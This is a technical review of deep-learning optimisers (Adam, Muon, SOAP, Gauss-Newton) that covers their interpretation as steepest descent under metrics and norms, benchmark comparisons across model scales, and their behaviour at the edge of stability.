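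Invariance to reparameterization is a stricter test. The Fisher matrix passes it, but Adam's metric depends partly on the arbitrary units chosen for the model's parameters. The test doesn't single out one metric, since the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher also pass.

The metric reading is also more informative if it makes a prediction that could fail. If Adam worked because v approximates the diagonal of F, a better approximation should train faster. Roulet and Agarwala's per-example version of v was closer to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, but it trained worse.

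The spectral norm behind Muon also comes from a principle stated in advance. It is chosen to limit how much a layer's output moves, and that reason doesn't involve the gradient. The reason is specific enough to dispute, and *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (2026) objects that it ignores the nonlinearity that follows the layer.

### Ellipsoids and other unit balls

The unit ball of a norm is the set of steps whose length is at most 1. For a metric M, it is the ellipsoid of steps d with dᵀMd ≤ 1. If M = diag(4, 1), this is an ellipse that extends ½ along the first weight and 1 along the second. Steepest descent takes the step in the ball that lies furthest along the negative gradient. On an ellipsoid, this step changes smoothly as the gradient turns, and different gradient directions give different steps.

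Sign descent measures a step by its largest entry, so with two weights its unit ball is a square. The corner (−1, −1) is the best point for the gradients (100, 1) and (1, 100), and for any other gradient with two positive entries. An invertible matrix can't map gradients with different directions to the same step, so the matrix that reproduces sign descent, diag(|g|), has to change with the gradient. The spectral norm's ball also has flat faces and corners, and Muon's matrix (BBᵀ)^(1/2) changes with the momentum matrix for the same reason. *Riemannian Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Architectures* (Knight, 2026) considers norms that apply a p-norm to a matrix's singular values. The spectral norm is the case p = ∞, and only p = 2, the Frobenius norm, comes from a matrix metric.

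A Riemannian geometry assigns a matrix metric to each point of weight space, while a Finsler geometry assigns a norm, which needn't come from a matrix. *Gradient Descent using Duality Structures* (Flynn, 2017) defines Finsler geometry broadly, requiring only that the norm change continuously from point to point. *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (2022) also requires strong convexity. Under that definition, the norms behind sign descent and Muon aren't Finsler metrics, because their unit balls have flat faces.

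The difference matters for minibatch training. Suppose two equally likely minibatches give the gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The average gradient is (1, 1), so sign descent on it would step along (−1, −1). But the minibatch steps are along (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which cancel, so on average the weights don't move. A fixed matrix avoids this bias because the average of its steps is the step for the average gradient. Flynn proves that the bias is small when the gradient noise is small. Optimisers such as Signum and Muon reduce the noise by averaging gradients in the momentum before they apply the nonlinear operation.

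Steepest descent can also be ambiguous. For the gradient (1, 0), every point on one side of the square gives the same first-order decrease in the loss, so the rule doesn't determine how the second weight changes.

### Two norms for one Adam step

*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single Adam step without bias correction is steepest descent under two quite different norms, with the momentum b in place of the gradient.

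In one reading, step length is measured by the metric M = diag(√v + ε), whose unit ball is an ellipsoid. Minimising the linearised loss plus a penalty on the squared length then gives the step −ηb/(√v + ε), as in the derivation of the metric-weighted step.

The other reading limits the length of the step to η, and takes that length to be the largest value over all weights of

|dᵢ| (√vᵢ + ε)/|bᵢ|.

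The unit ball is now a box that extends |bᵢ|/(√vᵢ + ε) in each direction along weight i. The steepest step goes to the corner whose signs are opposite to b's, and multiplying that corner by η gives the Adam step again.

Suppose b = (0.1, 0.02), both entries of √v are 0.2, and ε is negligible. The step is then −η(0.5, 0.1). In the first reading, this step comes from a circle, because M is 0.2 times the identity, and in the second it comes from a box five times as wide as it is tall.

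The half-widths of the box are the distances that Adam moves the weights, divided by η, so the box is built from the step it is meant to explain. The same construction works for any rule that moves each weight against the sign of its momentum. The second reading does explain something if the widths have a meaning of their own. In Orvieto and Gower's formula, each width is the factor by which noise shortens that weight's step, so the box limits how far each weight moves according to how reliable its gradient is. The first reading comes closer to a metric chosen in advance, since M doesn't contain b. If b doubles while v stays the same, the step doubles and M doesn't change, whereas the box has to grow. The two readings also lead to different conditions for stable training, so they can be tested against each other.

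### Muon as people use it

Crawshaw and colleagues write that the spectral-norm interpretation "does not entirely apply" to Muon in practice. Crawshaw gave the reasons in a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper. The derivation covers one matrix, while a network has many. The derivation also doesn't explain why Muon fixes the length of its step instead of letting the step shrink with the gradient. Finally, Muon runs alongside Adam, which updates the weights Muon doesn't and uses a different learning rate.

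A suitable norm can accommodate the objections on Crawshaw's list. It defines the length of the whole step as the largest of the spectral norms of the changes in the Muon matrices and the box norm of the change in all the other weights, with the box norm multiplied by the ratio of Muon's learning rate to Adam's. Under this norm, Muon and Adam together, with an exact polar factor, are steepest descent with a fixed step length. But the norm includes the ratio of two tuned learning rates, and its box depends on the momentum itself, so it describes the combination without explaining why anyone should choose it.

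The framework has been more useful as a source of new optimisers. Crawshaw and colleagues tuned 36 variants on a language model with 124 million weights. MuonMax, which penalises the length of the step instead of fixing it, reached a loss of 3.791, against 3.604 for the usual combination of Muon and Adam. Adding a rule that shortens steps when the predicted loss would fall below a known lower bound reduced the losses to 3.576 for MuonMax and 3.551 for the combination. Both methods are steepest descent under norms built from the spectral norm, so the metric reading alone didn't predict which would do better. In slides on the work, Crawshaw introduces MuonMax's norm with the words "a new norm falls from the sky" and ends by asking why Muon works better than Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent.

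### Momentum

The universality theorem doesn't cover every step of an optimiser with momentum, because momentum can produce an uphill step, which no positive definite matrix can produce from the current gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for long enough that its moving average b is also 1, and then the weight passes its minimum and the gradient becomes −1. At β = 0.9, b falls to 0.8 on the next step and stays positive for six steps in total, during which the weight moves uphill.

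Researchers have several ways to restore the metric form, and each changes what the metric describes. Shoji and colleagues replace the loss with its average over a window of steps, which can fall steadily even if the loss itself sometimes rises. They also suggest combining the weights and their velocities into one vector. A natural quantity to minimise is then the loss plus half the squared velocity, like the energy of a ball rolling with friction. This energy stops falling for an instant whenever the velocity is zero, so the theorem needs a slightly different function, and the resulting metric measures changes in the weights and velocities together. Surace and colleagues point out that in mechanical models of momentum the metric appears in the kinetic energy, where it sets the inertia in each direction.

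Crawshaw and colleagues treat b as an estimate of the gradient. The step is then steepest descent on a linear model of the loss with slope b, and it lowers the real loss only when b is close enough to the current gradient.

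## How much training speed do the approximations cost?

For the usual language model, a full Gauss-Newton step is also a natural gradient step. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 45 and 150 million weights with such steps. The larger model reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP needed 292 and Muon about 860. Each Gauss-Newton step took so much computation that the method is a target for optimisers that need less computation, rather than a replacement for them.

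### Full Gauss-Newton without the matrix

Abreu and colleagues never build the Gauss-Newton matrix. At each step they

1. replace the network with its linear approximation around the current weights;
2. replace the loss on that linear network with a quadratic, its second-order Taylor expansion;
3. search for the weights that minimise the quadratic;
4. move the real weights part or all of the way there, choosing from five step sizes between a quarter and the whole distance.

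A Gauss-Newton step with η = 1 would reach the minimum in line 3. Finding that minimum is a training problem in itself, which Abreu and colleagues solve approximately by running Muon on the quadratic. For the larger model, each Muon step uses 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a single Gauss-Newton step on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 Muon steps.

Each method was trained to a loss of 3.25 with a batch so large that enlarging it further would barely have reduced the number of steps. The batch was 240 million tokens for Gauss-Newton and SOAP, and 40 million for Muon and AdamW. Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and 16 times fewer than Muon. The paper's abstract gives 5.4 for both comparisons, but that figure applies only to SOAP.

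Abreu and colleagues also ran a layerwise version, which minimises a separate quadratic for each layer while holding the other layers fixed. It reached the target in 78 steps. When two layers can each correct the same error, both do, and together they overshoot. This version therefore needed a wider choice of step sizes, down to 4% of the full distance.

Ignoring the correlations between layers therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and another factor of 3.7 separates the layerwise version from SOAP. SOAP, Shampoo and Muon all ignore those correlations too, so most of their slowdown comes from approximations within each layer. Possible causes include the Kronecker factors, the square root and the use of minibatch gradients instead of per-example ones, but these runs don't show how much each contributes. Newton-Muon, which restores only the correlations among a layer's inputs, took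 about 6% fewer steps than Muon at a much smaller batch size.

Another variant linearised the network but kept the exact cross-entropy loss instead of replacing it with a quadratic. It performed about as well as Gauss-Newton, so the quadratic approximation slows training only a little.

### Why fewer steps did not mean less time

Many machines can share the work of computing one large-batch gradient, so with enough machines, training time depends mostly on the number of sequential steps. But the 1,800 Muon steps inside each Gauss-Newton step must also run in sequence, so the 54 Gauss-Newton steps contain about 100,000 sequential ones. Abreu and colleagues estimate that their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Their runs to the target loss took two to three days with Muon and AdamW, and 15 to 30 days with SOAP and both versions of Gauss-Newton.

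Very large batches also waste data. At the batch sizes above, SOAP used about 70 billion tokens to reach the target and Muon about 35 billion, although SOAP took a third as many steps as Muon. Gauss-Newton used about 13 billion.

Gauss-Newton's advantage disappears at smaller batch sizes. When Abreu and colleagues trained the larger model on a fixed budget of 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed similarly at batches of up to 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW, which had reached 3.4 with a batch of 1.2 million, ended above 4.4. Noise limits progress with small batches because every optimiser needs many steps to average it out. Curvature becomes the main limit only once the batch is large enough to remove most of the noise.

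The design also limits how much progress Gauss-Newton can make per token. Its inner loop runs Muon on an approximation of the loss, so Abreu and colleagues treat the result of running Muon on the real loss, with the same small minibatches, as the best Gauss-Newton could do. The 5.4-fold gain measures how much progress one very large batch can support, so it doesn't imply that a better metric would make ordinary training five times faster.

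### What the running averages add

Frans and colleagues compared the low-compute methods with one another at a fixed batch size. They trained a language model with 162 million weights and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and both averaging constants separately for each optimiser. Every run used the same starting weights and data order, and Adam always updated the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights.

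SPlus rotates the gradient into Shampoo's eigenvectors, as SOAP does, but then takes the sign of each entry instead of dividing by a running average. AdaMuon takes Muon's step and divides each entry by the root of a running average of that entry's square. In the table, the number after SPlus and SOAP gives the steps between eigenvector updates. The last column is the product of the two before it, a rough estimate of the time needed to reach the same loss as Adam.

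| Optimiser | Final loss | Steps, relative to Adam | Time per step, relative to Adam | Time to equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | 3.006 | above 1 | 1.0 | above 1 |
| Adam | 2.982 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 0.80–0.83 | 1.07 | 0.86–0.89 |
| SPlus, 100 | 2.962 | 0.80–0.83 | 1.3 | 1.04–1.08 |
| AdaMuon | 2.950 | 0.74–0.77 | 1.07 | 0.79–0.82 |
| SOAP, 100 | 2.946 | 0.71–0.74 | 1.2 | 0.85–0.89 |
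| SOAP, 10 | 2.939 | 0.66–0.68 | 3.1 | 2.0–2.1 |

In an informal summary, Frans and colleagues estimate that these matrix methods gain around 30% over Adam, and that the best and worst of them differ by a further 5–10%. The ranking by time is less certain than the ranking by steps, because the time per step depends on the hardware.

SOAP reached a lower loss than Muon, although Muon followed steepest descent under the spectral norm more exactly. An exact step has equal singular values, so the ratio of its largest singular value to the average is 1. That ratio was close to 1 in Muon's steps, between 2 and 3 in SOAP's, and about 12 in Adam's. Giving Muon more Newton-Schulz passes didn't close the gap in loss, and neither did updating SPlus's eigenvectors more often. These results suggest that following steepest descent under the spectral norm isn't the only reason these methods work.

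Three pairs of optimisers isolate the effect of dividing by a running average. The division lowered the loss by 0.024 between Signum and Adam, which work on individual weights, by 0.016 between SPlus and SOAP, which work in the basis of Shampoo's eigenvectors, and by 0.014 between Muon and AdaMuon, which both start from Newton-Schulz. Switching from Adam to Muon lowered the loss by 0.018, so the effect of the running average was about as large as that of the polar factor. All these differences exceed the tuning uncertainty of 0.003 to 0.008 that Frans and colleagues report, but they come from one architecture and one data set.

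Muon's step matches Shampoo's only without the averages over past gradients, and the paired tests show that dropping those averages slows training. The tests don't show that AdaMuon approximates the whitening metric more closely than Muon does, because AdaMuon computes its running average for individual weights after the polar factor has mixed them. Frans and colleagues describe the division that uses this average as a separate adjustment that shortens steps where the gradient is noisy, as in Orvieto and Gower's formula for Adam. They leave open whether the gradient varies because minibatches are chosen at random or because weights oscillate during training.

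Frans and colleagues found that a coarse running average, with only one number per row and one per column, works as well as the full one. AdaMuon's loss fell slightly, to 2.943, and SOAP's stayed the same. SOAP also kept most of its gain when they rotated only the input side of each layer, which cut its memory use to about 41%. Some of the information that separates SOAP from Adam is therefore unnecessary, at least at this scale.

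### Model size, tuning and the AdamW baseline

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted Muon to larger models by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of each matrix's update, according to *MuonAll* (2025). It then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon was consistently twice as fast as AdamW in Moonshot's tests on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion weights.

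Independent benchmarks found smaller gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. On the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss. They also fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training data. To calculate another optimiser's speedup, they used this curve to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match its loss, then divided that by the amount of data the optimiser used.

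No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon, SOAP and other matrix methods were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast on the model with 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss no longer improved results on downstream tests, where the average score was 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but that is almost six times the size of the largest model tested.

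Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger claims to weak baselines. Several papers had compared new optimisers with AdamW under the settings used for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, as large a gain as many papers reported for their new optimisers. Wen and colleagues also criticise Moonshot for using the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimisers and for comparing models partway through training. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, and the ranking of optimisers can change as it does.

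*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* disputes that the speedup declines with model size. With the right rules for adjusting the settings to a model's width and depth, matrix methods stayed nearly 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the gain quickly vanished. One recommended rule is to reduce weight decay in proportion to the layer width. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest model from the smaller ones, and the full search they describe to check this prediction was for AdamW. Part of the decline they measured may therefore reflect poor settings for Muon and SOAP.

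Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a different ranking after training about 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights. The best optimisers on their largest model were AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW with a second, slower momentum average, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient. Neither uses a matrix preconditioner. Muon did well across their tests, but only with weight decay on its weight matrices, which the original version of Muon lacks.

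Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours optimisers that average over longer periods. This fits the Gauss-Newton runs, where better curvature information helped only at large batch sizes. On larger models the two studies used similar batch sizes, but Wen and colleagues searched higher learning rates and tuned Muon's matrices separately from the embeddings.

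Semenov and colleagues found that either SOAP or AdamW could perform better at 583 million weights, depending on the settings. AdamW won when they raised the weight decay, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, and removed an extra loss term that SOAP's designers had used.

The benchmarks also disagree on long runs. Wen and colleagues measured run length in multiples of the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. Muon did best at one to four times that amount, but SOAP overtook it at eight times on two of the three smaller model sizes, and at 16 times on both models they tested. They suspect that SOAP's running average of squared gradients becomes more useful in longer runs, which would fit the paired tests of Frans and colleagues. In the largest runs by Semenov and colleagues, who tuned their settings mainly on shorter runs, SOAP beat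 AdamW in short runs but fell behind it in long ones.

### SOAP and Muon on a 30-billion-weight architecture

Khona and colleagues compared optimisers at a scale closer to that of commercial models. They matched the typical size of a weight's change across optimisers so that a learning rate could carry over, which avoided tuning each one separately. The calculation used for this matching also explains the factor of 0.2 in Moonshot's version of Muon.

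The polar factor of a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n ≤ m, has n singular values equal to 1. Its squared entries therefore add up to n and average 1/m, so multiplying it by √m gives entries with a typical size of 1. If the gradients are mostly noise, AdamW's momentum with β₁ = 0.9 shrinks the noise to √(0.1/1.9) = 0.23 of its original size, while √v doesn't shrink. A typical entry of AdamW's step is therefore about 0.23, and multiplying Muon's √m-scaled step by about 0.2 roughly matches it. SOAP needs no such factor, since rotating a step doesn't change its length.

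Khona and colleagues compared SOAP and Muon on the architecture of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. The batch was about 24 million tokens. Their stabilised version of SOAP used a different estimate of L and R, whose condition number is the square root of the usual one. This version had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run. Muon with an exact polar factor also did slightly better than ordinary Muon. Khona and colleagues recommend SOAP when memory isn't a constraint.

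The edge is small and the comparison has gaps. Matching the step sizes doesn't guarantee that either optimiser gets its best learning rate, and Khona and colleagues didn't tune ε. They also fused each attention layer's three matrices into one before applying Muon, to match their version of SOAP. Treating the matrices separately might have helped Muon.

The contrast with AdamW was clearer, especially at large batch sizes. On a 30-billion-weight model trained on 3 trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW when both used batches of 25 million tokens. Muon remained stable at two and three times that batch size, while AdamW became unstable and less efficient. Downstream test scores were more mixed. At equal batch sizes, Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics and AdamW 79.7, while both averaged about 62.2 on coding. On a 72-billion-weight model, Muon with twice AdamW's batch size scored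 higher on coding (63.5 to 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 to 84.0).

These results don't directly contradict the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. The batches here were far larger, which favours matrix methods, and AdamW wasn't tuned as exhaustively. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert also processes only a fraction of the batch. With 8 of 128 experts active for each token, a batch of 24 million tokens gives each expert about 1.5 million on average, while the shared layers process all of it.

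Several large models have been trained with Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists Moonlight and Kimi K2, which use the factor of 0.2, and DeepSeek-V4, which uses 0.18. *Gram Newton-Schulz* adds Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5. These models show that Muon works at this scale, but not how much faster it was than a well-tuned AdamW would have been.

### Training time and other kinds of data

Most of the speedups above are measured in steps or tokens. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) also measured time, on two small language models and two small vision models. Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both were given the same amount of data. When they were given the same amount of time, Muon led on the vision tasks but AdamW led on the language tasks, because the optimiser's own calculations took over half of the training time in the standard implementation of Muon. The models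 were small and ran on a single processor, and these calculations take a much smaller share of the time in the setups that *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes.

Muon was also harder to tune. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* simulated trying a single setting drawn at random from a fixed pool, and the expected shortfall from the best setting was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. Someone who can run only a few trials may therefore get less from Muon than the fully tuned benchmarks suggest.

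Outside language modelling, the gains can be much larger. In *Beyond Adam*, Harari, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They tuned each optimiser on two materials, liquid water and a solid acid. SOAP reached AdamW's best force error 4.9 times faster on the acid and 5.8 times faster on water, measured in training time.

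Muon's accuracy relative to AdamW depended on the material. On the acid, its errors were about 7% lower than AdamW's for energy and 8% lower for forces. On water, its energy error was about twice AdamW's (1.53 versus 0.77 meV per atom).

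## How does the preconditioner affect the stability of training?

The stability limit for plain gradient descent, η < 2/λ, assumes a quadratic loss, whose largest curvature λ is constant, but a network's curvature changes during training. When each step uses the gradient of the whole data set, the curvature usually rises to the limit and then stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. RMSProp and Adam also reach this regime, where curvature largely sets the size of their metric. Muon reaches a limit of this kind too. Calculating that limit from the spectral norm gives roughly the right value, but calculating it from Muon's implicit matrix metric does not.

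### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

In the slides *The Optimization Dynamics of Adaptive Gradient Methods*, Cohen (2023) follows a small image classifier trained with η = 0.01. The sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) therefore has a stability limit of 2/η = 200. When the sharpness climbs past 200 during training, the weights swing back and forth along the steepest direction, each time more widely, and the loss goes up. On a quadratic loss the weights would diverge, but here the sharpness drops below 200, the swings die away, and the sharpness starts to climb again. The loss still falls over the long run.

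Why the sharpness climbs remains unclear, but Cohen and colleagues explain why it drops, using an argument they credit to a 2023 paper by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the centre of the swing w̄, along the steepest direction u. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλu + ½x²∇λ.

The middle term produces the swings. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the centre, so it moves the weights towards lower sharpness at every step, and moves them further when the swings are wider.

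The loss L(a, b) = ½ba² − b shows how increases and decreases in curvature can balance. The curvature along a is b, and the gradient with respect to b is ½a² − 1. With η = 0.01, each step at a = 0 raises b by 0.01, so the curvature along a increases. When a² exceeds 2, the gradient with respect to b is positive and b falls. The two effects cancel at b = 200 and a = ±√2, where a step turns a into (1 − 0.01 × 200)a = −a and leaves b unchanged.

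### Adam's limit

With the momentum rule B ← βB + G, the limit on the sharpness rises to (2 + 2β)/η. Adam uses a moving average instead, which raises the limit further, to

**(2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η),**

or 38/η at β = 0.9. The limit applies to the effective sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioner times the Hessian. It is exact only if the preconditioner stays fixed, and Adam's changes at every step.

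Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether it matters that v changes during training. They took v from partway through a run of Adam, held it fixed and trained the same network again from scratch. The effective sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. When they let v change as usual, the effective sharpness of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 settled near the same limit at every learning rate they tried, and near the matching limit when they changed β. This held even at β₂ = 0.9, where most of the weight in v is on the last ten or so steps. The same happened in three convolutional networks. Other adaptive methods, including AdamW, RMSProp and AdaGrad, settled at or just above their own limits. At extremely small learning rates, however, the effective sharpness sometimes levelled off below the limit.

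Most of these experiments used small vision networks and full batches. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two newer studies of language models. One reports similar behaviour under AdamW in models of up to 7 billion weights, and the other finds it common but not universal.

The ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising under Adam after the effective sharpness has levelled off. Gradient descent can recover stability only by moving to a flatter region, but Adam can also shorten its steps by raising v. This lets Adam move into sharp regions that gradient descent could not enter at the same learning rate.

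### The RMSProp loop

The mechanism is easier to follow in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When the curvature exceeds the stability limit for the current step size, the weights oscillate. The oscillations produce larger gradients, which raise v, the running average of squared gradients. A larger v shortens the steps until the oscillations die down. The gradients then shrink, v decays, and the steps lengthen until they reach the stability limit again.

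On the one-weight loss ½λx², an RMSProp step turns x into (1 − ηλ/√v)x. When ηλ/√v = 2, or √v = ηλ/2, x flips sign at each step without changing size. For v to stay at that value, the gradient λx must also have size ηλ/2. So x jumps between η/2 and −η/2, and √v is proportional to the curvature λ, even though RMSProp computes v only from gradients.

When v comes mostly from oscillation, √v settles at 50η and 0.5η for two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1. Dividing by √v then corrects the whole imbalance between them, but it corrects only part when v comes mostly from gradient noise. What Adam's metric measures therefore depends on which source dominates v.

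Fong and Yang (2026) prove in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that the loop works on a loss that curves in only one direction. Under RMSProp, the effective sharpness can't stay above or below the limit by any fixed margin forever, and they bound how many steps it can spend on either side. The result is weaker with momentum. For β = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, they prove only that the effective sharpness can't stay below about 99.5% of the limit forever, and some paths above the limit still approach the minimum.

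With several weights, effective sharpness can be misleading, because a weight that never moves can push it far above the limit. If a weight starts exactly at its best value, so that its gradient is always zero, its v decays towards zero and its entry in M⁻¹H grows until ε caps it. Fong and Yang instead measure the curvature along the preconditioned gradient, M⁻¹g. When they trained a ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without momentum, the effective sharpness stayed well above the limit, while the curvature along M⁻¹g stayed close to it for most of training. In networks as large as GPT-2 medium, they also found that successive full-batch gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected from the swings.

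### The central flow

Following every swing is difficult, especially when the weights oscillate along several directions at once. In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues average over the swings. For gradient descent, the average of x is zero, so the middle term of the expansion disappears. The average of x² is an unknown variance σ², and the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇λ).

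This differential equation is the central flow. Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, its rate of change must be zero, and only one variance achieves that:

σ² = −2⟨∇λ, ∇L⟩/‖∇λ‖².

In the example with b = 200, ∇λ is (0, 1) and ∇L at the centre is (0, −1). The formula gives σ² = 2, which matches a = ±√2.

For RMSProp it helps to absorb the learning rate into the metric by setting M = diag(√v)/η. The step is then −M⁻¹g, and the limit on the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹H is 2. An oscillation δ at the limit satisfies Hδ = 2Mδ. If mᵢ is the entry of M for weight i, the oscillation adds 2mᵢδᵢ to that weight's gradient, and the average square of this addition is 4mᵢ²σᵢ². With g for the gradient on the averaged path, v stops changing when

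vᵢ = gᵢ² + 4mᵢ²σᵢ².

Since vᵢ = η²mᵢ², dividing by vᵢ gives

1 = gᵢ²/(η²mᵢ²) + 4σᵢ²/η².

Cohen and colleagues show that an M satisfying these conditions solves an optimisation problem. It is the diagonal matrix that minimises

**tr(M) + (1/η²) gᵀM⁻¹g, subject to H ≤ 2M,**

where H ≤ 2M means that dᵀHd is at most 2dᵀMd for every d, so that the effective sharpness is at most 2. The equation above is the condition for a minimum, with the oscillation term as the price of the constraint. AdaGrad's metric minimises a similar sum, but without the constraint, so curvature doesn't enter it.

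If H is diagonal, each weight has its own problem, and the solution is

mᵢ = the larger of |gᵢ|/η and Hᵢᵢ/2.

If two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1 and each has a gradient of 0.1, their entries in M at η = 0.01 are 50 and 10. The first is half the weight's curvature, and the second is the weight's gradient divided by η. At η = 1 the entries are 50 and 0.5, each half of its weight's curvature. The Hessian thus enters the metric through oscillation, not through the Fisher approximation that Kingma and Ba proposed.

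Of the two terms being minimised, the trace is the sum of the reciprocals of the step sizes, so minimising it makes the steps as large as stability allows. If M didn't have to be diagonal and H were positive definite, minimising the trace alone would give M = H/2, and the step would point in Newton's direction. The other term, gᵀM⁻¹g, is the rate at which a small step lowers the loss, so minimising it slows training. Its weight shrinks as η grows. Cohen and colleagues compared metrics along RMSProp's path and found that minimising the trace alone lowered the loss faster than RMSProp's own metric. RMSProp's metric usually beat plain gradient descent with the largest stable step, but it did worse at small learning rates.

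The result describes v only after v has caught up with the current weights. In the experiments, this usually happened some time after training reached the edge of stability, and v then kept up with its predicted value even at β₂ = 0.99.

### The pull towards flatter regions

The oscillations also push RMSProp towards lower curvature, as they do in gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues first study this effect in a simplified RMSProp with one step size for the whole network. At the edge of stability, the step size averages 2/λ, the longest stable step at the current weights, whatever the learning rate η is. η then matters only through the size of the oscillations. If v depends only on the current gradient, the variance of the oscillations is about η²/4, so a larger η pushes the weights more strongly towards flat regions.

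A larger η can therefore slow progress at first, because part of each step goes into lowering the curvature. Later the network is in a flatter region where 2/λ is larger, and it trains faster. Cohen and colleagues checked this by removing the pull toward lower curvature from the central flow but keeping its step-size rule. The altered flow moved into sharper regions, took shorter steps and eventually fell behind the original. Full RMSProp gave the same result. An optimiser therefore both adapts to the curvature and changes it, which an analysis at a single point in training would miss.

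Cohen and colleagues tested the central flows on small networks. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer to classify images, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba network to sort sequences. They used both squared error and cross-entropy loss, and started each optimiser and its central flow from the same weights. The optimiser generally stayed close to its central flow, much closer than to a flow that ignores the oscillations. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations.

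The predictions were less accurate at large learning rates, with activation functions that have sharp corners, such as ReLU, and often with cross-entropy loss. The derivation is heuristic and does not cover minibatches or momentum. Most practical uses of Adam involve both, so the claim that curvature sets the metric is best supported for full-batch RMSProp.

### Muon above the expected limit

The same test can be applied to Muon, whose implicit preconditioner is (BBᵀ)^(−1/2). *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* reports full-batch runs on a network with five hidden layers of width 200, trained on 1,600 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. The preconditioner was computed from the singular values that Newton-Schulz produced, rather than by assuming that they all equal 1. With β = 0.9 and Muon's form of momentum, the expected limit on effective sharpness is 3.8/η. At both learning rates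 tested, the effective sharpness went clearly above this limit, but the loss did not diverge.

For example, let W be a 3 × 3 matrix with loss ½‖W‖², using the Frobenius norm, so that the gradient is W. An exact polar step without momentum subtracts η from every singular value, and a value below η changes sign. Suppose one singular value is 0.1η. The preconditioner multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1/(0.1η), so the effective sharpness is 10/η, five times the stability limit of 2/η. If the preconditioner stayed fixed, the value in that direction would go from 0.1η to −0.9η, then to 8.1η, and diverge. But Muon recomputes the preconditioner at each step, so the next step takes −0.9η back to 0.1η.

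*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* suggests that the effective-sharpness limit fails for Muon for a different reason, that its preconditioner isn't diagonal and so its updates line up poorly with the eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw et al., 2026) finds that the limit also fails for sign descent, which is RMSProp with no memory in v. Sign descent has a diagonal preconditioner, so this result counts against the lack of a diagonal preconditioner as a full explanation. Sign descent and Muon both rebuild the preconditioner from the vector it is about to multiply, so neither has the build-up of squared gradients that shortens RMSProp's steps.

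### Sharpness under a norm

Islamov and colleagues replace the matrix with the norm that defines the step. Their generalised sharpness is the largest value of dᵀHd over all steps d of length 1 in that norm. For a matrix metric M, this is the effective sharpness. For other norms, it differs from the effective sharpness and is often hard to compute. Islamov and colleagues estimate it by searching from several random starting points, which can miss the true maximum.

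They also define the curvature D along the step that the optimiser actually takes. For steepest descent under any norm, with g* for the dual norm of the gradient, the change in the loss is exactly

−η(1 − ηD/2)(g*)².

The loss falls if D is below 2/η and rises if D is above it. If the loss first falls steadily and then bounces up and down, D therefore has to climb to 2/η and hover there. The generalised sharpness is a maximum over all directions, and the formula doesn't force it to settle at 2/η.

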